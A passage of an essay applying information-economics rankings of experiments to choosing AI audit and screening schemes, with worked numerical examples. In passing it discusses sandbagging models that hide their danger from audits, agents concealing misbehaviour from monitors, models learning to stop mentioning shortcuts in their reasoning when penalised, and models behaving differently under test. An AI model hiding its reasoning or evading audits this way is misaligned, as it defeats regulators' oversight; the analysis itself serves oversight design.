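
The bound on L is essential because knowing that the options are release or hold back isn't enough. Blackwell showed in 1953 that with two states, comparing experiments only on decisions with a limited number of options gives the same order as comparing them on all decisions.

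With three or more states, limiting the options can make it possible to rank more pairs. Chen (2025) proposes two rankings that cover more pairs than Blackwell's order and applies them to decisions with two options and to problems of motivating an agent. No such ranking could place Liu's monitor A above monitor B, because the supervisor in that example had only two options and still did better with monitor B.

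The table also depends on the assumption that 10% of models are dangerous. The choice between the schemes depends on L multiplied by the odds that a model is dangerous, and the schemes are equally good when this product is 0.875. If the regulator knows only that between 5% and 15% of models are dangerous, the crossing point could be anywhere from 5.0 to 16.6. Even if the share is fixed at 10%, the crossing point could be anywhere from 4.5 to 17.1 under the ranges used earlier for the audit's error rates.

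A regulator can check its stated range for L against its past decisions. If it holds back a model that the deep audit cleared, it is acting as if L were above 17.1, or as if dangerous models were more common than it says. If it releases a model that the broad screen flagged, it is acting as if L were below 4. A regulator that says L is about 5 but regularly holds back models that the deep audit cleared should not use that figure to choose a scheme.

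Many regulators will have to use the same scheme for several decisions. In the earlier example, the regulator's L is 5 for models that the developer can withdraw and 20 for the rest. The audit saves 0.115 per model over the screen in the first group, and the screen saves 0.34 per model over the audit in the second. A regulator that must use one scheme for both groups should choose the audit only if at least 75% of its cases are models that can be withdrawn.

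Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, gives an example in which this restriction changes the ranking. Two specialised sources and a general one have these values in two decisions:

| | First decision | Second decision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 0.725 | 0 | 0.3625 |
| Second specialist | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.3625 |
| General source | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

Someone who can pick a source after learning which decision they face should prefer access to the two specialists, but someone who must rely on one source for both decisions should prefer the general one. A government that writes a single audit requirement into law usually has to rely on one source for both.

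### When worse models call for stricter action

A regulator may be unable to give a range for L but still know something about the form of its decisions. *Comparing Location Experiments* (Lehmann, 1988) argues that dominance in every decision problem is too strict a basis for comparison and proposes counting only monotone decisions, in which higher states call for higher actions. For a regulator, that means worse models call for stricter action.

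Economists often define such decisions by a condition called single crossing. If a stricter action is better than a milder one for some model, it must also be better for every more dangerous model. The schemes must also satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that for any two states, a higher reading is stronger evidence for the worse state over the milder one.

When both conditions hold, one scheme ranks above another in Lehmann's order if it is at least as good in every monotone decision. In the earlier example of two estimates of a model's capability, the more precise estimate ranks higher.

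Kim (2023), in *Comparing information in general monotone decision problems*, gives another pair that only Lehmann's order can rank. In a version adapted to AI, a quarter of models are safe, half are moderately dangerous and a quarter are severely dangerous. Two tests give high readings at these rates:

| | Safe | Moderately dangerous | Severely dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep test reads high | 0% | 50% | 100% |
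| Flat test reads high | 17% | 33% | 67% |

A clerk with the steep test's results can't imitate the flat test. To match the flat test's rates for safe and severely dangerous models, the clerk would have to change a sixth of the low readings to high and a third of the high readings to low. Moderately dangerous models would then get a high reading 42% of the time, compared with 33% on the flat test.

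Kim showed that Lehmann's order allows noise that depends on the state, provided that it is more likely to raise readings in milder states and lower them in worse ones. Here, noise that raises one in six low readings for safe models and lowers one in three high readings for the others reproduces the flat test exactly. Such noise can only weaken the link between danger and high readings, so it never helps with a monotone decision.

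The flat test can help with other decisions. Suppose a regulator must decide which models to enrol in a repair programme that helps only moderately dangerous models, because safe models don't need it and it doesn't work on severely dangerous ones. After either reading from the steep test, the chance that a model is moderately dangerous is one half, so the regulator makes the right choice 50% of the time. With the flat test, the regulator is right 54% of the time. This decision isn't monotone, because enrolment is right for moderately dangerous models but wrong for both safer and more dangerous ones.

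Lehmann's order is also easy to check. Kim cites a result by Jewitt that, under the monotone likelihood ratio property, one scheme ranks above another exactly when it dominates in Blackwell's sense for each pair of states. An analyst can therefore test two states at a time, whereas such tests can't establish Blackwell's order when there are more than two states. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2024) points out that the two orders coincide when there are only two states, so the broad screen and the deep audit remain unranked.

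Later work has widened the range of decisions that Lehmann's order covers. Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, replaced single crossing with a weaker condition that applies only when the stricter action is at least as good as every action between it and the milder one. They note that this is useful for deciding when to stop, which for a regulator might mean how long to keep testing a model before ruling on it. Kim extended the order to actions with several parts, such as a limit on who may use a model combined with a level of monitoring.

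Some release decisions fit the pattern well. If a regulator is concerned about how much a model could help an amateur build a weapon, it can place models on one scale, from no help to a great deal of help. It can also order its options from open release, to access for approved users, to no release. More dangerous models then call for tighter limits.

The pattern does not hold when models can fail in different ways. Liu's monitors A and B both read high most often for agents that exploit loopholes and least often for agents that conceal what they are doing. If we order the states from concealing to honest to exploiting, both monitors satisfy the likelihood condition and monitor A ranks above monitor B in Lehmann's order. But that ordering of the states is useless to a supervisor who wants to restrict both kinds of misbehaviour, because the honest agents are in the middle. If we put the honest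 agents first, neither monitor satisfies the likelihood condition.

The condition can also fail on a single scale of danger if the most dangerous models hide their danger best, as one of the sandbagging models did in the auditing game described earlier. If a severely dangerous model tends to get a lower reading than a moderately dangerous one, a regulator that relies on Lehmann's order may pick the wrong scheme.

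Auditing games can reveal this problem if researchers plant flaws of increasing severity and check that high readings become more common at each step. The results may not hold for models more deceptive than those in the games. Researchers can also test the assumption about the regulator's decisions. *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) studies how to tell from people's choices whether their preferences satisfy single crossing. A simpler sign that the assumption fails would be an official who treats a severe case more leniently than a moderate one and can give a good reason for it.

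### How much the wrong scheme can lose

Instead of limiting the decisions, a regulator can measure how far one scheme falls short of dominating another, and may choose to ignore a small shortfall. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of this shortfall called deficiency, as Mariucci (2016) explains in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*.

Suppose a clerk with results from scheme A tries to imitate scheme B as closely as possible. In each state, the error is the total variation distance between the imitation and the real scheme, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of signals. If a scheme only flags or clears models, this is simply the difference between the two flag rates. The deficiency of A relative to B is the smallest error that the clerk can guarantee in the worst state:

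δ(A, B) = min over garbling rules M of max over states of TV(A followed by M, B).

If the deficiency is zero, the clerk can imitate B perfectly and A dominates B.

To imitate the deep audit with the broad screen's results, the clerk should report a flag for a fraction *a* of the screen's flags and for none of its clean results. This flags too few dangerous models, by 0.5 − 0.9*a*, and too many safe ones, by 0.4*a* − 0.05. The larger error is smallest when the two are equal, at *a* = 0.423. To imitate the screen with the audit's results, the clerk should keep all the audit's flags and change 51.7% of its clean results to flags.

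| | Flags a dangerous model | Flags a safe model | Error in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep audit | 50% | 5% | |
| Best imitation from the broad screen | 38.1% | 16.9% | 0.119 |
| Broad screen | 90% | 40% | |
| Best imitation from the deep audit | 75.9% | 54.1% | 0.141 |

These errors also limit the losses from replacing one scheme with the other. Wang proves the standard result that the deficiency equals the largest advantage B can have over A in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, whatever the decision maker's starting beliefs. Replacing the deep audit with the broad screen can therefore lose at most 11.9% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, and replacing the screen with the audit can lose at most 14.1%.

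A regulator that would accept a loss of 13% of that difference could treat the screen as a substitute for the audit, but not the reverse. This ranking is weaker than dominance because the errors add up along a chain. If one scheme can imitate a second with an error of 0.1, and the second can imitate a third with the same error, the first may imitate the third with an error as large as 0.2.

Each limit equals the actual loss for some decision. When L is 1, the screen loses 0.119 more than the audit if 31% of models are dangerous, and the audit loses 0.141 more than the screen if 66% are. For the decisions in the running example, the limits are far above the actual losses. When L is 5, payoffs differ by up to 5, so the limit on the loss from choosing the screen is 0.60 per model, but the actual loss is 0.115. If L is 1,000, the limit is 119 units per model, which is too high to reassure the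 regulator. Deficiency is most useful when the worst outcome is bounded and not far worse than the others, which is hard to assume about catastrophes.

The method needs no assumption about how common dangerous models are, but it does need good estimates of the error rates. At the favourable end of the earlier ranges, the audit flags 70% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. The screen imitates the audit with an error of 0.20, and the audit imitates the screen with an error of 0.06. At the unfavourable end, where the audit's rates are 30% and 10%, the screen's error falls to 0.02 and the audit's rises to 0.21, so the ranking reverses. A regulator should repeat the calculation at both ends before treating one scheme as a substitute for the other.

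### A smaller limit when the base rate is known

Deficiency covers every possible share of dangerous models, including 66%. A regulator that knows the share is near 10% can find a tighter limit. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the informativeness gap between two sources of forecasts as the largest advantage one gives over the other in any decision, with payoffs scaled so that the payoff of each action differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes.

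To apply this to the running example, we can treat each audit result as a forecast of the chance that the model is dangerous. The deep audit then gives forecasts of 5.5% and 53%, and the broad screen gives forecasts of 1.8% and 20%. For any threshold t, let S(t) be the average amount by which a scheme's forecasts fall below t, counting zero for forecasts above it. When the forecasts are accurate, the audit's gap over the screen is

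2 × max over t of [S(t) for the audit − S(t) for the screen].

The audit's lead over the screen is largest at a threshold of 20%, where S is 0.131 for the audit and 0.100 for the screen, and the gap is 0.062. The screen's largest lead over the audit is 0.041, at a threshold of 5.5%. A regulator holds back a model when the chance of danger exceeds 1/(1 + L), so these thresholds correspond to L = 4 and L = 17.1. As L rises, the regulator stops ignoring the screen at 4 and starts ignoring the audit at 17.1.

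We convert a gap into the units of the running example by multiplying it by (1 + L)/2. The largest loss from choosing the screen is then 0.155 per model when L is 4, and the largest loss from choosing the audit is 0.369 when L is 17.1. Both figures are exact. When L is 5, the loss from choosing the screen is at most 0.19, while the limit from the deficiency is 0.60.

A regulator could lose more by giving up the audit than by giving up the screen if the loss is measured by the informativeness gap, but the reverse is true if it is measured by deficiency. The two measures disagree because the audit does worst when most models are dangerous, and the informativeness gap leaves out that case when the base rate is 10%.

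Officials can also use the gap to compare forecasts that are slightly wrong, which matters if they take an auditor's probabilities at face value. Feng and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who is right and certain on 99% of days. On the rest, the forecaster gives a 49% chance of rain when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. These forecasts are more useful than ones that always give a perfectly accurate 50%. Feng and colleagues also used the gap to compare language models' forecasts of the weather and Bitcoin.

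Their method for estimating the gap from data needs pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Weather forecasters get an outcome every day, but a regulator may never learn whether a model it held back was dangerous. It would have to rely on auditing games and on its assumption that 10% of models are dangerous. If that assumption and the error rates are right, the deep audit should flag about 9.5% of all models and the broad screen about 45%, and the regulator can check these rates.

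### Judging a population instead of a model

Another way of ranking schemes starts from the share of models that each one flags. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers a decision maker who doesn't know how common each state is but sees how often every signal occurs in the whole population. The decision maker works out which mixtures of states could have produced those frequencies, then chooses the action whose worst result across those mixtures is best. A decision maker without a prior could instead limit regret.

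One scheme is "robustly more informative" than another if this decision maker does at least as well with it in every such problem. Rosenthal proved that this holds exactly when the first scheme's null space lies inside the second's. A scheme's null space is the set of changes in the mixture of states that leave the frequency of every signal the same, so the condition means that the second scheme misses every change that the first misses.

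Equivalently, one scheme is at least as good as another in Rosenthal's order exactly when some matrix turns the first scheme's table into the second's. Blackwell's order also requires that matrix to be a garbling rule, whose entries are probabilities, while Rosenthal's order allows entries below 0 or above 1. The clerk's earlier attempts to imitate each of the running example's two schemes with the other failed only because they needed "probabilities" of 1.46 and −0.31. Rosenthal's order allows both entries, so the two schemes are equally good in it.

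If a share x of models is dangerous, the deep audit flags a share 0.05 + 0.45x of all models and the broad screen flags 0.4 + 0.5x. A regulator can solve for x exactly from either figure. As matrices, both tables are invertible, so their null spaces contain only zero. With two states, all schemes that flag dangerous and safe models at different rates tie with one another, so even a scheme that flagged 51% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones would tie with a perfect test.

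With more states, the order can separate schemes that Blackwell's order leaves unranked. In a version of Rosenthal's example, a model may have a backdoor, be sandbagging or be healthy. One scheme identifies every backdoor but can't tell sandbagging from health. The other has three possible results:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sandbagging | 0% | 50% | 50% |
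| Healthy | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A regulator could work out the share of models in each state from the frequencies of the three results. The perfect backdoor test gives only the share with backdoors, so it ranks lower in the prior-free order. But it is the better scheme for a regulator deciding whether a particular model has a backdoor.

The prior-free order therefore suits decisions that apply to the whole population, such as whether to require a licence for every frontier model. It is a poor guide to releasing models one at a time. In the running example, it would only confirm the regulator's assumption that 10% of models are dangerous. If L is 5 and the regulator must treat all models alike, it would release them all and lose 0.5 per model with either scheme. If it could act on each deep-audit verdict instead, it would lose only 0.295 per model.

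The order also assumes that the regulator sees enough models to know the frequencies exactly. With 1,000 models, the typical error in the estimated share of dangerous ones would be about 2 percentage points with the deep audit and 3 with the broad screen. With 20 models, the typical errors would be 15 and 22 points, too large to be much use when the true share is 10%. Frontier developers don't release thousands of models a year, so in practice the two schemes would not be tied.

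A mistake in the error rates may show up as an impossible result. If the deep audit flagged only 3% of a large population, less than its supposed false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimated share of dangerous models would be −4%. A regulator that ran both schemes on the same models could also compare their estimates. If the audit flagged 9.5% and the screen flagged 60%, the implied shares would be 10% and 40%, so at least one scheme's table of error rates would have to be wrong.

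## Checking how developers, models and auditors respond

Every ranking so far assumes that one decision maker uses the information and that the state doesn't react to being observed. A tumour doesn't change when a hospital buys a better scanner, but a developer can prepare for an audit or train a model to pass it, and an auditor can choose findings that make the auditor look good. According to Christensen and Demski, only a Blackwell comparison shows that one source is better than another regardless of how it is used, and even that comparison leaves out strategic behaviour.

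How developers, models or auditors respond can reverse a dominance ranking. In an invented example, one test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and another flags 80% and 20%, so the first test dominates. If developers then learn to get dangerous models past the first test, so that it flags only 40% of them and still flags 10% of safe ones, the second test dominates, because randomly discarding half of its flags gives the same 40% and 10%. Blackwell's theorem still holds, but the regulator's table of flag rates is out of date.

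### Public results that destroy insurance

More information can also do harm when nobody cheats. A single decision maker can ignore a result, but can't make everyone else ignore it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a community of identical people who can trade what they have but can't change what they produce should pay nothing to learn together which future state will occur. The news can make them worse off if they would otherwise have insured one another.

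Suppose that each developer has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of a flaw that will cost it 64 in damages. Before anyone knows which models have the flaw, an insurer can break even by charging every developer 6.4, which leaves each with 93.6 for certain. If a perfect public audit comes first, no insurer will cover the flawed models for less than 64, and the other developers don't need cover. Before the audit, each developer then faces a 90% chance of keeping 100 and a 10% chance of keeping 36. If the benefit of money grows with its square root, this gamble is worth the same as 92.2 for certain. Every developer is therefore worse off in advance with the audit, even though it is more informative than no audit.

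The example assumes that nobody can use the audit result to prevent the damage. If the audit let developers repair every flaw cheaply, it would save an average of 6.4 per developer, far more than the 1.4 lost through the lack of insurance. A government could also avoid the 1.4 loss by requiring developers to buy insurance before the results come out.

### Experts who act for their audience

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that an employer can do worse by seeing more of what an expert does, even if nobody else sees it. In a version adapted to AI, a company's safety lead must prepare for one of two equally likely threats, an insider or outside hackers. The lead is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, doesn't know which, and wants the board to think well of them. A skilled lead's evidence always points to an insider when there is one. In every other case, the evidence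 is no better than a coin toss.

If the board sees only whether the lead prepared for the right threat, the lead does best by following the evidence, and is right 62.5% of the time. Now let the board also see which threat the lead prepared for. If it expects leads to follow their evidence, it will put these probabilities on the lead being skilled:

| | The threat was an insider | The threat was hackers |
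|---|---|---|
| Lead prepared for an insider | 67% | 50% |
| Lead prepared for hackers | 0% | 50% |

Preparing for an insider never makes a lead look worse and sometimes makes them look much better, so every lead does it regardless of the evidence. That choice is right only half the time, and because all the leads act alike, the board learns nothing about their skill.

Secrecy isn't always best. If a skilled lead could also recognise hackers at least 75% of the time, leads would follow their evidence even with the board watching, and the board could judge them better. Prat also cites Bengt Holmström's earlier result that more information about a worker never hurts an employer who can write pay contracts based on all of it. More information can do harm when the expert is mainly protecting a reputation.

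The timing of disclosure matters too. Prat shows that the more reliably an employer sees outcomes, the more often it can look at decisions without causing conformity. Many open-government laws let officials keep their discussions secret until they have decided. A rule on AI companies' internal safety debates could similarly delay publication until outsiders can see how the resulting decisions turned out.

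### Developers who fake compliance

Car makers have used "defeat devices" that reduce emissions only during tests. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test when the party being tested can secretly alter what the test measures. If developers lose nothing by faking, no test conveys any information, since every developer would fake whatever score is most likely to win approval.

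If faking is costly, the regulator can set a pass mark above the standard it wants models to meet. Suppose that models with a true safety score of 0 or more are acceptable, approval is worth 1 to a developer, and each point of faked score costs 0.5. With a pass mark of 0, a developer can profitably fake a pass for any model with a true score between −2 and 0. With a pass mark of 2, faking a pass for a model with a true score below 0 would cost more than 1, so its developer doesn't try. The developer of a model with a true score of 1 spends 0.5 to make it look like a 2. Every acceptable model passes and no unacceptable one does, but developers of acceptable models with true scores below 2 have to fake the difference.

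When faking is too easy for any pass mark to deter it, the best test lets some unacceptable models pass part of the time, so that their developers have less to gain from cheating. A regulator can do better if it can detect how much a developer has faked. The test then needs more than two possible results, so that the regulator can give a good result less weight when it finds more faking. Regulators can also try to make faking harder, for example by keeping test questions secret so that developers can't train on them.

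Christensen and Demski reach a different conclusion about how strict a rule should be. In their example, the owner of an asset can pay for information about its value before selling it, but buyers can't tell how good the information is. Without regulation, the seller provides the cheapest quality. A regulator can require more, but the seller may be able to pay to redesign the transaction so that it only appears to comply. Buyers aren't fooled, so the seller's net gain measures the benefit to everyone:

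| Required quality | Actual quality if the seller must comply | Net gain | Actual quality if the seller can redesign | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 580.0 | 67 | 580.0 |
| 85 | 85 | 600.6 | 75 | 588.9 |
| 90 | 90 | 601.3 | 77 | 588.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 600.0 | 80 | 586.1 |

The best requirement is about 90 if the seller must comply, but about 85 if it can redesign. A stricter rule would still improve the information, but the seller would spend so much on appearances that the improvement wouldn't be worth the cost. An AI developer might similarly spend money splitting a major release into updates too small to require an audit.

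One result supports a tougher pass mark and the other a milder rule, partly because the developer's spending on faking is counted in only one of them. Perez-Richet and Skreta ignore that spending and look for the test that leads to the most accurate approvals, while Christensen and Demski count it as waste. A regulator worried about catastrophe might reasonably ignore a developer's wasted money, but it should be more careful if faking also uses up safety staff's time.

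Christensen and Demski admit that regulators who try to predict responses will make mistakes. They do not settle whether those mistakes would do more harm than the current practice of judging reports by general qualities.

### Inspectors who commit and reviewers who know more

Before 2002, oversight of US auditors relied heavily on firms reviewing one another's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then created a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares the two systems in a model whose logic also applies to AI audits.

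An auditor examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good projects always get a clean report. Bad projects also get a clean report unless the auditor spots the problem, and the auditor is more likely to spot it by working harder. Someone acting for investors then checks some of the clean reports, and the auditor pays a penalty if a check exposes a bad project. The checker is either a peer reviewer, who has private evidence about the project and decides how much to check after seeing the clean report, or a public inspector, who has no private evidence but commits to an amount of checking before the auditor starts work.

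A reviewer without good evidence is tempted to skip a thorough check after a clean report, because the report suggests that the project is good and the check hardly seems worth the expense. The auditor foresees this and works less hard. The inspector avoids the problem by promising to check anyway. Private evidence lets the reviewer concentrate on suspicious reports, and it makes auditors work harder because they know that a bad project is more likely to be checked.

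These results use one illustrative set of numbers. A bad project loses 100, and an exposed auditor pays 80. Perfect work would cost the auditor 50, and a check certain to reveal the truth would cost 62.5. Both costs rise with the square of the effort.

| | Auditor catches a bad project | Check exposes a missed one | Projects that are bad and go ahead | Loss per project, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
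| Reviewer with no private evidence | 15% | 37% | 27% | 34.8 |
| Inspector who commits | 19% | 48% | 21% | 34.0 |
| Reviewer with perfect evidence | 32% | 80% | 7% | 20.4 |

Gao and colleagues prove that the reviewer is the better choice only if the private evidence is informative enough. With these numbers, a reviewer who learns either the truth or nothing must learn the truth more than about 5% of the time. But the reviewer lets fewer bad projects go ahead only if that figure is above about 27%. Between the two thresholds, peer review has a lower overall loss but lets more bad projects through. A government that had underestimated the harm of a failed project would regret choosing peer review.

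The threshold rises if checks become more expensive, because a reviewer may then decide not to follow up a suspicion. It also rises if the penalty for auditors increases. Auditors then become more careful in both systems, but the reviewer responds by checking less, while the inspector promises to check more.

Blackwell's order still works within peer review, where more informative evidence always makes investors better off. It can't compare peer review with inspection, because the tables of error rates for inspectors and reviewers leave out the ability to commit. An inspector with no private evidence can therefore do better than a reviewer with a little.

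The running example has the same difficulty. When L, the loss from releasing a dangerous model, is 5, a regulator has reason to hold back models flagged by the broad screen only if more than 8.2% of all models are dangerous. If the threat of being held back led developers to make safer models and the dangerous share fell from 10% to 8%, the regulator would no longer want to carry it out. With the deep audit, the threat remains credible until the share falls to 2.0%.

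Peer reviewers may go easy on firms that will later review them, a risk that Gao and colleagues leave to future work. AI evaluators may face similar pressure, since those with the deepest access, such as METR, depend on the developers they evaluate for that access.

### Paying for honesty and good conduct

A regulator may want a scheme to reward good conduct, and the best scheme for that may not be the most informative one. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) studies someone who must rely on an expert's report but can collect a little independent data and pay the expert based on both.

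Suppose a regulator asks a developer what share of its model's answers are harmful, then tests one answer chosen at random. The result x is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The developer reports a share r and receives 1 − (r − x)². If it believes the share is 20%, it expects to receive 0.84 if it reports 20% and 0.8175 if it reports 5%. One answer is too few to estimate the share, but it is enough to give an honest report the highest expected payment, and larger payments would strengthen the incentive. With two independent tests, the regulator can also get the developer to reveal how uncertain it is about the share, but no finite number of tests is enough to obtain its median estimate.

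Azrieli and colleagues rank one data source above another if the first can be used to obtain at least as much honest information. This order ranks every pair that Blackwell's does, and some others. The condition is the same as in Rosenthal's prior-free order, so the broad screen and the deep audit tie here too.

Fines show what this means in practice. Suppose a regulator fines a developer 100 whenever the deep audit flags its model. The expected fine is 50 for a dangerous model and 5 for a safe one. The regulator can create exactly the same expected fines with the broad screen by charging 59 for a flag and paying the developer 31 for a clean result:

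0.9 × 59 − 0.1 × 31 = 50 for a dangerous model, and

0.4 × 59 − 0.6 × 31 = 5 for a safe one.

The two arrangements are the same to a developer that cares only about its average payment. However, a regulator that can impose fines but can't pay rewards can't use the screen to copy the audit's fines. Azrieli and colleagues show that such limits on payments make the order stricter and, in some cases, turn it back into Blackwell's order. The tie between the two schemes is therefore of little use to a regulator with ordinary legal powers.

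Economists have studied a related problem, in which an employer can't see how hard a worker tries and must base pay on an imperfect signal. In the simplest versions, a Blackwell-dominant signal is at least as good for setting pay as the signal it dominates. By the early 1980s, economists knew that this isn't always true if the worker's attitude to risk depends on the effort they choose. Son Ku Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a test that ranks more pairs of signals than Blackwell's theorem. The test compares how strongly each signal's possible results distinguish the intended effort from slightly less effort. The more widely this strength varies across results, the less the employer has to pay to motivate the worker.

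*Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* finds that even this test can seldom compare the information produced by two audit policies, although a weaker test often can.

More precise measurement can even make people work less. *Does improved information improve incentives?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) considers a worker who is paid only if output passes a threshold. If the threshold is high, the worker can reach it only with some luck, and a more precise measure removes that luck, so the worker has no reason to try. Similarly, if a regulator offered lighter supervision only to companies with outstanding audit scores, making the audit more accurate could discourage an average company.

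### A penalty that hides a model's shortcuts

Developers can also use the results of a monitoring scheme to train the model it monitors. If a developer penalises any mention of a shortcut in a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts before this training and mentions 90 of them, then takes 80 afterwards and mentions 40. The drop in mentions looks like an improvement, but the number of unmentioned shortcuts has risen from 10 to 40.

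Reading a model's reasoning along with its actions is at least as informative as watching the actions alone, as long as the model would write and do the same things in both cases. Training on the reasoning breaks that condition. A regulator that ranked companies by how often their models admitted to taking shortcuts might push the companies towards this kind of training. Models may also act differently when a situation looks like a test.

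### Questions to ask before trusting a ranking

Before relying on a claim that one scheme dominates another, a regulator can ask:

1. Who else will see the results, and what will they do with them? A report that only the regulator reads is closer to Blackwell's single decision maker than a published one.
2. Did the people who planted flaws in the auditing games know which scheme they had to get past? If not, the error rates may apply only until developers learn how the scheme works.
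3. How much would it cost a developer to make a dangerous model pass, compared with what approval is worth?
4. Will anyone use the results to train models, set fines or judge careers? Each of these gives someone a reason to change what the scheme observes.
5. After a clean report, will the inspector still want to check, and does the law require it?

A regulator that can't predict the response to a scheme can still calculate how large a response would change which scheme it should choose. When L is 10, the broad screen has an expected loss of 0.46 per model and the deep audit 0.545. If developers learned to evade the screen and its detection rate fell from 90% to below 81.5%, the deep audit would become the better scheme, unless they had also learned to evade the audit.

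## Combining schemes under a limited budget

If schemes were free and nobody changed their behaviour in response, a government would run both the broad screen and the deep audit, since the two together are at least as informative as either alone. Governments have to choose because money and expert staff are scarce, and because each extra person who sees a developer's secrets might leak them. How much a second scheme adds, and on which models, therefore matters more than which scheme is better alone.

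### The screen and the audit together

Suppose the two schemes make independent errors, so that among dangerous models, and likewise among safe ones, the screen's result doesn't help predict the audit's. Out of 1,000 models, a regulator that runs both would see:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 45 | 18 | 71% |
| Only the audit flags | 5 | 27 | 16% |
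| Only the screen flags | 45 | 342 | 12% |
| Neither flags | 5 | 513 | 1% |

When L, the loss from releasing a dangerous model, is 5, the regulator should hold back a model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 17%. It therefore holds back only the models that both schemes flag. Its expected loss is 0.293 per model, compared with 0.295 using the audit alone, so adding the screen barely helps. When L is 20, the cut-off falls to about 5%, so the regulator holds back any model that either scheme flags. Its expected loss is then 0.487 per model, compared with 0.56 using the screen alone.

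For some values of L, the bundle is no better than one of its parts alone. If L is 6, the regulator should hold back every model the audit flags and release the rest, so the screen's results never change a decision.

### Which models to audit

A regulator that runs the screen first can save audits by using them only where they might change its decision:

| Models audited after the screen | Audits per 1,000 models | Loss per model, L = 5 | Loss per model, L = 20 |
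|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.410 | 0.560 |
| Those the screen flags | 450 | 0.293 | 0.560 |
| Those the screen clears | 550 | 0.410 | 0.487 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.293 | 0.487 |

When L is 5, auditing only the flagged models gives the full benefit of the bundle with 45% of the audits. If the regulator skipped the screen and audited 450 models at random, its loss would be 0.408.

The same rule is useless when L is 20, because the regulator would hold back a flagged model even after a clean audit. It should audit the models that the screen clears, in case the screen has missed something. Auditing suspicious models is therefore a good rule only when the regulator would release a suspicious model that passed its audit. If L is 5 for models that the developer can withdraw and 20 for those it can't, the regulator should audit the flagged models in the first group and the cleared models in the second.

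The best order depends on the relative cost of screens and audits. When L is 5, screening first takes 1,000 screens and 450 audits. Auditing first and screening only the flagged models leads to the same decisions with 1,000 audits and 95 screens. Screening first is cheaper if a screen costs less than about 61% of the price of an audit.

Even if two tests cost the same and one dominates the other, it may be better to run the weaker one first. Whitmeyer and Williams (2026), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, adapt an example of this from the statistician Eitan Greenshtein. In an AI version of the example, 80% of models are safe, one test is right 75% of the time and the other 67%, and the regulator releases only models that pass both. A model that fails the first test doesn't need the second. The stronger test passes 65% of models and the weaker one 60%, so running the weaker test first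 means fewer models need a second test, and the final decisions are the same.

### When both schemes make the same mistakes

Each scheme's error rates don't show how often the audit and the screen make the same mistake. Both may miss the same dangerous models or flag the same safe ones, and these two kinds of overlap have different effects. In this table, "shared detections" means that the audit catches only dangerous models that the screen also flags, and "shared false alarms" means that the audit wrongly flags only safe models that the screen also flags.

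| | L = 5 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Better scheme alone | 0.295 | 0.560 |
| Both, independent errors | 0.293 | 0.487 |
| Both, shared detections only | 0.268 | 0.560 |
| Both, shared false alarms only | 0.295 | 0.460 |
| Both, shared detections and false alarms | 0.295 | 0.560 |

When L is 20, the audit helps by catching unsafe models that the screen missed, so the benefit disappears if the audit misses the same models. When L is 5, it helps by clearing safe models that the screen flagged by mistake, so the benefit disappears if the audit flags them too. Shared false alarms alone also raise the loss from auditing only flagged models to 0.320 at L = 5, which is worse than auditing every model without a screen.

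The last row of the table is the worst case for every decision. Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, prove that two such schemes always have a single worst pattern of overlap, which every other pattern dominates. If neither scheme dominates the other, the worst pattern is the one in which they disagree least often. Here that pattern produces the three-level scheme described earlier, with results of high, medium and low concern, so the regulator learns no more than it could from one graded report.

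Cheng and Börgers also show that some kinds of correlation between errors are better than independence. If the screen flagged every dangerous model that the audit flagged but none of the safe ones, any model flagged by both would be dangerous, and the loss at L = 5 would fall to 0.250. If every dangerous model were flagged by at least one scheme and the false alarms overlapped, any model that passed both would be safe, and the loss at L = 20 would fall to 0.360. A government can try to reduce shared misses by requiring auditors to use methods that differ from the screen's. It can measure the overlap only by running both schemes on the same set of planted flaws.

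Without such measurements, a cautious regulator might choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all possible overlaps between the schemes. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) shows that with two states and two actions, this policy is to use the better source and ignore the other.

A third action can make the second source useful again. Suppose the regulator may also restrict a model to approved users, with these illustrative losses:

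| | Dangerous model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 12.5 | 0 |
| Restrict | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 1 |

De Oliveira and colleagues' method splits this into two smaller decisions, whether to restrict a model rather than release it and whether to hold it back rather than restrict it. Restricting rather than releasing reduces the loss on a dangerous model by 10 and adds 0.5 to the loss on a safe one. This is the same ratio as when L is 20, so the screen is the better scheme to use. Holding back rather than restricting reduces the loss on a dangerous model by another 2.5 and adds another 0.5 on a safe one, the same ratio as when L is 5, so the audit is better. The regulator should hold back models that both schemes flag, restrict those that only one flags and release the rest. Its loss is then at most 0.428 however the schemes' errors overlap, compared with at least 0.485 if it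 uses only one scheme.

### Complements and substitutes

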